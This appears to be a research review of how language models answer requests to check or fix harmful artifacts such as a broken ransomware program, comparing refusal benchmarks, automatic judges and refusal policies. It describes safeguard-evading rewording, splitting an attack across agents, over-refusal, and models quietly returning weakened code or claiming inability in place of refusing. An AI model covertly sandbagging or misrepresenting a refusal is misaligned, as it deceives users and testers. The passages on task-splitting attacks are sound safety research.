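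In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), language models read each request and labelled what a fully cooperative answer would provide. "Operational" answers contain something a person could act on, such as a script, a procedure or an analysis of weaknesses. "Inert" answers are opinions or explanations that exist only as prose. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0 per cent of 2,490 prompts, while a pair from different companies agreed on 75.9 per cent of a smaller set of 399, though the smaller set may have been harder to label.

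Under this scheme, a diagnosis of the encrypting program would probably count as operational, which seems right. A bare "yes, this one works" would probably count as inert, although it could help the extortionist with five programs and one attempt more than a script would. The labels also don't account for other help the user could get, so they only roughly measure marginal uplift.

### One artifact, several tasks

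One published design keeps the artifact the same and varies the task. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* gave models each of its harmful texts with nine different instructions. Any change in a model's behaviour on the same text must come from the instruction or from chance. To limit chance, the researchers used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. They also ran 50 texts three times on each model and found that no answer changed in meaning.

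This design can detect a model that refuses to extend a threat but will polish it. It can't detect over-refusal, because every text was harmful and the researchers considered the material too severe for any refusal to be a mistake. It also can't show which of two different treatments was correct.

Tests of this kind are rare for code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 public sets of prompts that test whether models refuse to produce malicious code. Most have the model write a program from a description. RMCBench is the main exception, and RedCode includes some supplied code.

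A third set, JAWS-Bench, tests something close to repair. AI agents receive 182 malicious projects, each with the body of one function missing, and must complete the code. The attacks succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. When the agents had only a written request, they accepted 61 per cent of the requests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the written requests came from RMCBench and described different programs, and because accepting a request is easier than producing a successful attack. They therefore don't show that agents finish malware more readily than they start it. A paired test would have the same agent write each project from a description and also complete it from partial code, and would score both tasks in the same way.

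### One task, harmful and harmless twins

The other design keeps the task the same and varies whether the request is harmful. JailbreakBench, also in Young and Moody's review, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless counterparts. Only about ten of the harmful ones concern malware or hacking.

For debugging, a suitable twin of the encrypting program would be a backup program that encrypts its owner's files and stops with the same error message. In both cases, the user asks the model to fix the program, and the same one-line change would work. A model that repairs the backup program and refuses to repair the ransomware can tell the two apart. But the test wouldn't show whether the model would have written the ransomware if asked, or how it would treat the administrator, whose file really is ransomware. Testing her case would require twins that contain the same program but differ in the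 conversation around it.

The comparison depends on how closely the twins match. If the harmful request contains the word "hack" and the harmless one doesn't, a model could pass by reacting to that word. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) shows one way to avoid this. It pairs requests refused for lack of knowledge with requests refused for safety, but the method would suit harmful and harmless twins too. The requests in each pair share the same action, object, sentence type and topic, and differ only in the main reason for refusing. The researchers then revised pairs that contained giveaway words such as "illegally" or that differed too much in wording.

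Many tests include only the harmless or only the harmful version of a request. *PurpCode* (2025) measures over-refusal with two sets of harmless coding prompts, of 750 and 589 prompts. A model that also helped with every harmful request could get a perfect score on both sets. Campbell and colleagues likewise studied only defenders. By contrast, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes tests whose main measure is whether the model avoided producing forbidden material, so a model that refused everything would score very well on them.

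*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a small Llama model that refused 99 per cent of a set of harmful prompts. Two explanations of its behaviour predicted that figure equally well, and only the results on harmless prompts could distinguish between them.

The most informative test would combine the designs by asking a model both to write and to fix each harmful program and its harmless counterpart. Going by Young and Moody's descriptions, none of the 13 sets does this.

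### An invented example

Suppose that researchers collect 100 harmful programs. They ask a model to write each one from a description and, in a separate conversation, to fix a broken copy. These invented results follow:

| | Refuses to fix | Agrees to fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Agrees to write | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The model refuses 75 per cent of the writing requests and 45 per cent of the repairs. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the 40 programs that the model treated differently in the two tasks. If the task made no difference, these should split roughly 20 and 20. The actual split is 35 and 5, which gives:

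(35 − 5)² / 40 = 22.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 22.5 or more about twice in a million. The model almost certainly treats the two tasks differently.

The refusal rates alone aren't enough to calculate this. A model that refused both tasks for 20 programs, only the writing for 55 and only the repair for 25 would also have rates of 75 and 45 per cent, but the test would give 11.25. Researchers therefore need to keep the result for every item. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that item-by-item results survived for only one of its three groups of prompts, so it had to analyse a paired comparison as if it were unpaired.

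A high value still doesn't show which treatment is right. To determine that, somebody has to read the answers and judge what they added. The model would fix 35 programs that it would not write. If most of those repairs corrected typing errors that the error message had already pointed out, they added little, and the model was reasonable to treat them differently from writing a whole program. If most of them supplied the one missing part that the ransomware needed to work, the model should have refused those too. The five programs it would write but not fix could be mistakes, or cases where a crude first version was harmless but a repaired one would not have been.

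The test also leaves out the 60 programs that the model treated the same way in both tasks, including the 20 it agreed to both write and fix, which may be the most dangerous results in the table. If the 40 mismatches had split evenly, its result would have been zero, even though the model would still have treated those 40 programs differently depending on the task.

Some mismatches could also be due to chance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* allowed for this by resending every refused prompt outside its harmful group four times, which took 18,072 extra conversations. Repeating each request in the invented example would show how often the model's answer varies by chance.

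### How reliable are automatic judges?

Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so researchers usually have software decide whether an answer is a refusal or is harmful. The nine-task study compared several of these programs with human judgement. Two annotators independently labelled 600 responses as harmful or harmless, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Measured against the human labels, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, two of Meta's safety classifiers, were about 80 per cent accurate. OpenAI's moderation tool was 81 per cent accurate, and the original Llama Guard and Google's Perspective API were below 73 per cent.

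The 0.89 and the 80 per cent are different measures, since accuracy is not corrected for lucky guesses. In the full study, the moderation tool classified about 28 per cent of responses as harmful. If the share was similar among the 600, a judge that called every response harmless would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, and the weaker judges may have done no better.

When the researchers varied the length or position of the harmful passage, they relied on people rather than automatic judges to label the responses, because those changes could affect the judges as well as the models. Human labelling for the paper took more than 300 hours.

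Models that judge code have similar problems. For MalwareBench, three experts labelled 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with them about 80.3 per cent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 69.3 per cent and GPT-4o mini 67.3 per cent. Merging the four quality grades into two raised GPT-4o's agreement to about 89.7 per cent, so it was better at separating poor code from good than at giving exact grades.

A judge can also measure the wrong thing. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a judge that was supposed to detect harmful answers was detecting cooperation instead. It flagged 61 to 70 per cent of the answers to harmless prompts, and on harmful prompts its results almost exactly matched the share of requests that the model hadn't refused.

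A judge that looks for offensive words would have the opposite problem with debugging. The repair that gets ransomware running might change one file name or number and contain nothing hateful, violent or sexual, while a long explanation for the administrator might mention victims, threats and extortion throughout. OpenAI's moderation tool seems to avoid the crudest form of this mistake. It correctly passed a response that quoted racist slurs in order to criticise them, and the researchers found that particular words had only a limited effect. But none of the ten categories of harm in their study covers malicious code, so even a perfect judge of those categories would pass the one-line repair.

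A person or program judging a repair needs to see the broken artifact as well as the answer, and check whether the answer makes the artifact work. For code, the most direct method is to run the result on a sealed machine. RedCode does this, and JAWS-Bench checks separately whether the agent complied, the attack succeeded, the code was valid and the code ran. When given written requests alone, the agents accepted 61 per cent, but only 27 per cent of the attacks ran from start to finish. Running the code doesn't help to judge a diagnosis given in words, whose value depends on whether the user can turn it into a repair.

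### Three gaps in the malicious-code tests

Young and Moody identify three problems that recur across the 13 prompt sets, which researchers released between July 2023 and October 2025.

The most basic problem is that automatic judges have no human baseline. None of the sets reports how well people agree with one another about whether each response is a refusal, and without knowing how often people disagree, nobody can tell how accurate a judge should be. Young and Moody make the broader claim that no set offers human agreement that could be used to calibrate a judge. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of MalwareBench, which mentions three experts, and with JailbreakBench, which includes 300 human judgements for checking its judge.

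Young and Moody recommend using several judges from different companies and reporting how well they agree, which should reduce the effect of any single model's bias. But if every judge overlooks a one-line repair, they will all agree and all be wrong, so a panel of models can't replace people who understand the code.

The second gap is that refusal rates from different prompt sets measure different things. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and the harmful purpose is explicit in some and disguised in others. In MalwareBench, models refused 60.93 per cent of the plain requests and 39.92 per cent after the researchers reworded them to get past safeguards. A model that refuses 80 per cent of the prompts in each of two sets may therefore be behaving quite differently in them. The mix of tasks also matters. In Young and Moody's unpublished tests of 13 coding models, each model's refusal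 rates for requests for information and matching requests for working code differed by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. An average over both kinds of request would depend heavily on how many of each the set contained.

Finally, the sets don't use the same categories. One sorts requests by the attacker's methods, another into 13 types of malware and a third into ten types of attack, while some have no formal scheme. Young and Moody propose a common list of 22 categories. That would make it easier to compare results for ransomware, for example, but requests to write ransomware and requests to fix it would still be in the same category. For checking tasks, researchers would also need to record what the user supplied and what the model was asked to do with it.

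### Do models follow their written rules?

A company's published rules are another standard for judging a model's answers. OpenAI says explicit guidance can reduce variation across similar prompts, which is the first half of consistency. Its tests don't measure this variation directly, because they score each response separately on how well it follows a rule.

Guo and Wolfe's tests contain 596 prompts on 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per point. An OpenAI model reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance. It then scores the response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is at least 6. GPT-4o passed on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent.

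The prompts cover every section of the rules that applies to text-only conversations, so some of them probably test the transformation rule. But the published scores are for whole sections or the whole document, and none covers checking tasks separately. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday situations, and they don't test agents that run programs.

Outside researchers have used more prompts per rule. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each of 46 OpenAI statements. They argue that a company's model should at least follow the company's own rules when judged by another copy of that model. By this standard, Anthropic's models scored 81.6 per cent, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad responses, so the scores don't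 estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use.

One result from Ahmed and colleagues shows how a judge can follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. OpenAI told models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to generic advice and admit a lack of expertise. The judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save a life. A judge applying the transformation rule could make a similar mistake by failing a model that tells a ransomware victim her files are beyond recovery, because this points out a fault in a harmful program. Ahmed and colleagues look most closely at two OpenAI rules, one on the style of refusals and one on imminent harm, and give no separate result for checking tasks.

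*Constitutional Adherence* describes how Anthropic tests Claude against its constitution. An AI investigator invents situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The investigator works from 40 areas of the constitution, and each conversation gets scores from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. A score of 0 can mean either that the dimension didn't come up or that Claude handled it competently but unremarkably, so an average near zero could come from a test with hardly any relevant cases.

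Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow the published rules and how they ensure it. For checking tasks, a useful report would give separate results for classifying, explaining, diagnosing and repairing the same artifacts. Developers would first have to decide what their rules require. OpenAI's transformation rule doesn't settle whether a model may answer "Will it work?", so a judge scoring that answer would have to make up the missing part of the rule.

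## How should an assistant answer a request to check or fix a harmful artifact?

OpenAI's transformation rule doesn't settle how an assistant should respond to "Will it work?", so the assistant needs another basis for deciding. Researchers and companies have defended four approaches: helping because the user already has the material, stopping once the assistant recognises the material as harmful, judging what the answer itself would add, and weighing the danger of an attack against the benefit to defenders. As their supporters present them, none allows an assistant to repair the extortionist's program. They differ most over verdicts (whether the program works) and diagnoses (why it fails), which give the user new information without changing the program.

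### Help, because the user already has it

The transformation rule is the clearest application of the first approach. Refusing to summarise a text leaves it in the hands of anyone who already has it, and deprives a moderator of useful help. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also permits sharing some other information that has both good and bad uses. For example, an assistant should answer a shopkeeper who asks how people commonly shoplift, although a thief could use the same list. OpenAI considers it impractical to withhold everything that someone might misuse, and it can act against the accounts of people who misuse what they are given.

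OpenAI's rule excludes repairs because fixing an extortionist's broken program would give him a working one. That reason doesn't settle whether an assistant should test a program he already has and tell him if it works.

### Stop on meeting harmful material

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* takes the opposite position. It argues that a morally conscious person who comes across harmful material during an ordinary task would be expected to stop immediately and report it, and that a model should ideally show the same awareness. A model that refuses to write extremist propaganda but translates it still helps the propaganda reach more readers. Stopping also requires less judgement than the other approaches, because the assistant only has to recognise the harm, without estimating uplift or guessing who is asking. The researchers don't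 think separate filters are enough on their own, since four that they tested missed much more harmful material under some conditions.

Refusing these requests most obviously hurts people who handle such material for work. The study itself depended on OpenAI's moderation tool to classify thousands of harmful responses. A supporter of refusal could reply that a model has to classify material to recognise harm at all, and that professionals can have specialised tools. Such tools would serve a moderator at a large platform, but not an administrator who finds ransomware at night and has only a general assistant.

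Reporting is also difficult, because a chat assistant usually has nobody to tell except the user. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It leaves any referral to the police to its own monitoring and human reviewers. In practice, the assistant would tell the user that the program is malicious and then stop, which would at least answer the administrator's first question.

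### Judge what the answer adds

OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail, using two requests for the same electrical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered the more technical version in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

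Their alternative, *safe-completion*, trains a model to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow. OpenAI used it for GPT-5, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, a model receives each request with the relevant safety rules, reasons about them and answers. A second model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the rest without showing it the rules, so that it learns to apply them unprompted. The new model learns to choose between answering in full, giving only general guidance, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives.

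The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and gets a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score can come from doing what the user asked or from serving the user's underlying needs in another way. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model has four possible replies to "Fix it":

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
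|---|---|---|---|
| A complete repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A hint about where the fault lies | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| An open refusal, with advice on isolating the machine and recovering files | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The last reply gets the highest reward because it is safe and still helps somebody in the administrator's position. The old training would not have rewarded it more than the bare refusal.

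OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Its earlier rule on illicit behaviour was based on whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and it lists troubleshooting as one way of doing so. Specific, actionable help is therefore unsafe, while general information is usually acceptable. But if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information.

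Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because these models differ in many other ways, the researchers also compared two models that differed only in safety training. In that comparison, safe-completion improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activities, the category that probably includes most requests to repair malware. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were relatively minor.

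The method also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. In a separate test, people compared the controlled pair's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

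None of these results separates troubleshooting from other requests. Debugging is a hard case for the method because an answer like "yes, it works" contains no detail to leave out, whereas an assistant can make a recipe safer by omitting the quantities. Yuan and colleagues' rule is about lowering barriers, so a grader may mark even a single word as unsafe, but the grader would have to know that the word helps someone choose between five programs.

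*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative variant, which keeps the model's refusals and adds explanations and constructive alternatives, instead of replacing the refusals with safe content. This may be the better approach for repairs, since a partial repair either doesn't help the user or gives too much help with something harmful.

### Weigh the danger against the benefit to defenders

Irregular, an AI security company, proposes rating requests by their technical content and ignoring what users say about their purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem this is meant to solve. Three leading models refused a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and delete the activity logs, but complied when the same request had a different introduction.

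To develop the framework, security experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them on several scales. They then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the scales until they found no more obvious ones. Five scales remained. The last two columns here show how they might apply to the encrypting program, though these ratings are illustrative and not Irregular's:

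| Scale | Range | "What does it do?" | "Fix it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attack that the model would carry out | Almost none to nearly all | Minimal | Meaningful or more |
| Harm that could follow | Negligible to catastrophic | Low | High |
| Expertise that the answer shows | Non-expert to more than ten years' experience | Several years' experience | Depends on the fault |
| Benefit to defenders | Negligible to essential | Significant | Negligible |
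| How often legitimate users ask | Extremely rarely to extremely often | Quite often | Extremely rarely |

The paper provides some support for the "Fix it" ratings. Its experts rated a request to encrypt a system folder on a remote computer as low as possible for both defensive benefit and legitimate use.

A company then turns the ratings into a policy. The strictest of three examples permits a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. With the ratings above, an assistant following it would explain the encrypting program but refuse to fix it. It would also refuse to strengthen a company's internet settings in one of the paper's examples, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block a lot of useful work. The other two policies use all five scales, so one of them may refuse a request if it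 is rare among legitimate users but permit it if it is common.

Ignoring stated intent seems wrong when the user admits to a crime. An extortionist who announces his plan would get the same explanation of the program as the administrator. Linder and colleagues reply that statements about purpose are unreliable because malicious users can hide their intentions. This is a good reason to ignore claims of innocence, which are easy to fake, but a weak reason to ignore admissions of guilt, which few people make falsely. A company could therefore use Irregular's ratings by default but refuse anyone who states a criminal purpose, as OpenAI does. Linder and colleagues also suggest giving verified users more access, much as OpenAI's Daybreak programme does.

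The first scale is also ambiguous for repairs. A one-line fix contributes very little to a long program if the scale measures the share of the work, but it could nearly complete the attack if the scale measures how much work remains afterwards, which Linder and colleagues also consider. The second reading suits debugging much better because it accounts for how close the program already was to working. The scale for expertise doesn't measure uplift either, since it ignores what the user already knows. Linder and colleagues suggest measuring uplift in future, although a single request rarely reveals how much the user knows.

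The framework is a way to write policies rather than a trained model, so it has no results to compare with OpenAI's. Experts also have to rate each request by hand, and they sometimes disagree about how much skill it involves. The framework does require a company to state what it thinks defenders would lose from a refusal, which the other three approaches don't.

### The four approaches and the six requests

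None of these sources discusses the encrypting program, so the answers below are inferences. They are for a user who gives no purpose. The first column uses OpenAI's limited version of the argument from possession.

| Request | The user already has it | Stop at harmful material | Judge what the answer adds | Weigh danger against benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this malicious? | Yes | Yes, then stop | Yes | Yes |
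| What does it do? | Yes | Only enough to explain stopping | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Will it work? | Unclear | No | Only if a verdict adds little | Depends on the policy |
| Why does it fail? | Probably not | No | General causes at most | Depends on the policy |
| Fix it | No | No | No | No |
| Run it and report | Not covered | No | Only if sealed off and the report adds little | Depends on the policy |

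All four approaches allow an assistant to identify the program as ransomware, but none allows it to make the repair. Three also allow a fuller explanation. Explaining the program and declining to fix it would therefore be acceptable under three of the four, and would give the administrator most of what she needs.

For the two disputed requests, an assistant can often answer a victim's question without answering an attacker's. If the user asks whether the program will work, the assistant can say that it doesn't assess whether attack programs work and that anyone who finds one should assume it does. This is sound advice for the administrator and gives the extortionist no information about his five programs. The assistant has to give the same reply whether or not the program works, because otherwise users could infer the answer from its refusal to give one. The US Department of Energy recognised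 this problem with its "no comment" policy.

If the user asks why the program fails, the assistant can warn that a crash may have left some files damaged, and recommend disconnecting the machine and keeping copies of everything. It doesn't have to identify the faulty line. Explaining the cause seems reasonable when the error message already states it, because rewording it adds very little. The malware analyst loses the most from this approach, so she has the best case for verified access.

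### Declining openly or only seeming to help

An assistant that decides not to help can say so, or it can pretend to help by returning a repair it knows won't work or telling an extortionist that a working program is useless.

Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) describes behaviour that may be of the second kind. Researchers at the security company asked GPT-5 for a malicious script. Instead of refusing, it returned a "safer" version that worked contrary to the request. Netskope concluded that this made the model unreliable for multi-step attacks, but doesn't say whether GPT-5 mentioned the change. If it did, it behaved roughly as safe-completion training intends. If it didn't, it misled its user. The researchers also asked for a new script rather than a repair.

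Deceiving a legitimate user by mistake does much more harm than deceiving an extortionist prevents. An administrator who is falsely told that the ransomware doesn't work may leave the server connected, and a malware analyst could spend days investigating a fault that the assistant introduced. Models often misjudge legitimate requests, and a user can challenge a mistaken refusal only if she knows that it happened. A false repair might delay an extortionist by a week, whereas an open refusal sends him straight to another model, but he can detect the false repair by running the program.

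Company rules mostly favour openness. OpenAI tells its models not to mislead people by making false statements or withholding information that would materially change their understanding. In one of its examples, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles and then give kilometres, because giving kilometres without comment would break the rule. Returning a harmless script in place of a working one without saying so would be a much more serious violation.

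OpenAI's honesty rule is a default that explicit instructions can override, so a business could in principle tell its assistant to mislead users, although OpenAI says that some such deception breaks its usage policies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid deceptive actions and either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, like a conscientious objector. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, which matters for debugging because a detailed reason could reveal the fault.

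Models have sometimes presented a refusal as an inability. For Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a researcher asked the older Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things using text characters. It said it could draw a cat or a mango, but not a bomb or tear gas. In about three-quarters of the pairs tested, it said it could draw the harmless item but not the harmful one, and it never did the reverse. Anthropic makes no claim about how common the behaviour is. In debugging, falsely saying "I can't find the fault" would be worse than an ordinary excuse, because the user could take it as evidence about the program.

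Hidden refusals also distort measurements of what models can do. OpenAI could count the questions GPT-6 Astra refused as correct only because the refusals were visible. If a model gives a deliberately bad answer instead, testers will probably mistake it for a lack of ability and underestimate the danger.

### Agents that see the whole project, or only a part

A chatbot may see only the program and the error message, but an agent working in the user's files can also see the surrounding files. A draft ransom note in the next folder would suggest that the user is the extortionist, and an incident report would suggest an administrator. Such evidence is usually better than the user's stated purpose because it is harder to fake. It also fits Irregular's approach reasonably well, since it comes from the project's content rather than the user's claims.

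An assistant that can act needs stricter limits than one that only advises. Linder and colleagues note that their framework rates some requests the same whether the model only writes the code or also runs it, and they suggest treating the two cases separately. A company could then let its assistant explain how to test a program safely without letting it run the program.

The opposite problem arises when several agents share the work. Suppose a coordinating agent gives one agent the error message, asks a second to correct a function that encrypts files, and has a third run the tests. The second agent may see only a small function and a failed test, just as it would if it were fixing a backup program. None of the four approaches would reliably make it refuse, because neither the material nor the answer looks harmful by itself.

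In Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Linder and colleagues discuss GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case in which individual requests could look minor but together supply decisive parts of an attack. They therefore call checks on single requests necessary but not sufficient. They recommend adding checks that assess requests together, take account of earlier interactions or limit what agents may do.

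OpenAI's rules partly address delegation. An agent that delegates work must make sure that the agents it uses stay within the limits agreed with the user and obey any order to stop. But those limits cover things such as permitted tools, time and spending, so an agent could respect all of them without learning what the project is for. The coordinating agent should therefore pass on any warning signs along with the task. It should also judge the combined result, since it may be the only agent that sees all the pieces.

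This fails if the coordinator is a criminal or a model with weaker safeguards. The agent that receives the task can't recover the missing context by being more careful, and refusing every unexplained test would make it useless for ordinary programming. The company that runs the agent may notice the harmful project by comparing requests across an account, unless the coordinator sends each piece to a different company.

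Honesty matters more when agents work together, because people may never read their messages to each other. If one agent returns a weakened fix without saying so, the coordinator may build on it and tell the user the job is done. An agent that declines part of a job should say which part, so that an administrator doesn't reconnect a server that nobody has finished cleaning.
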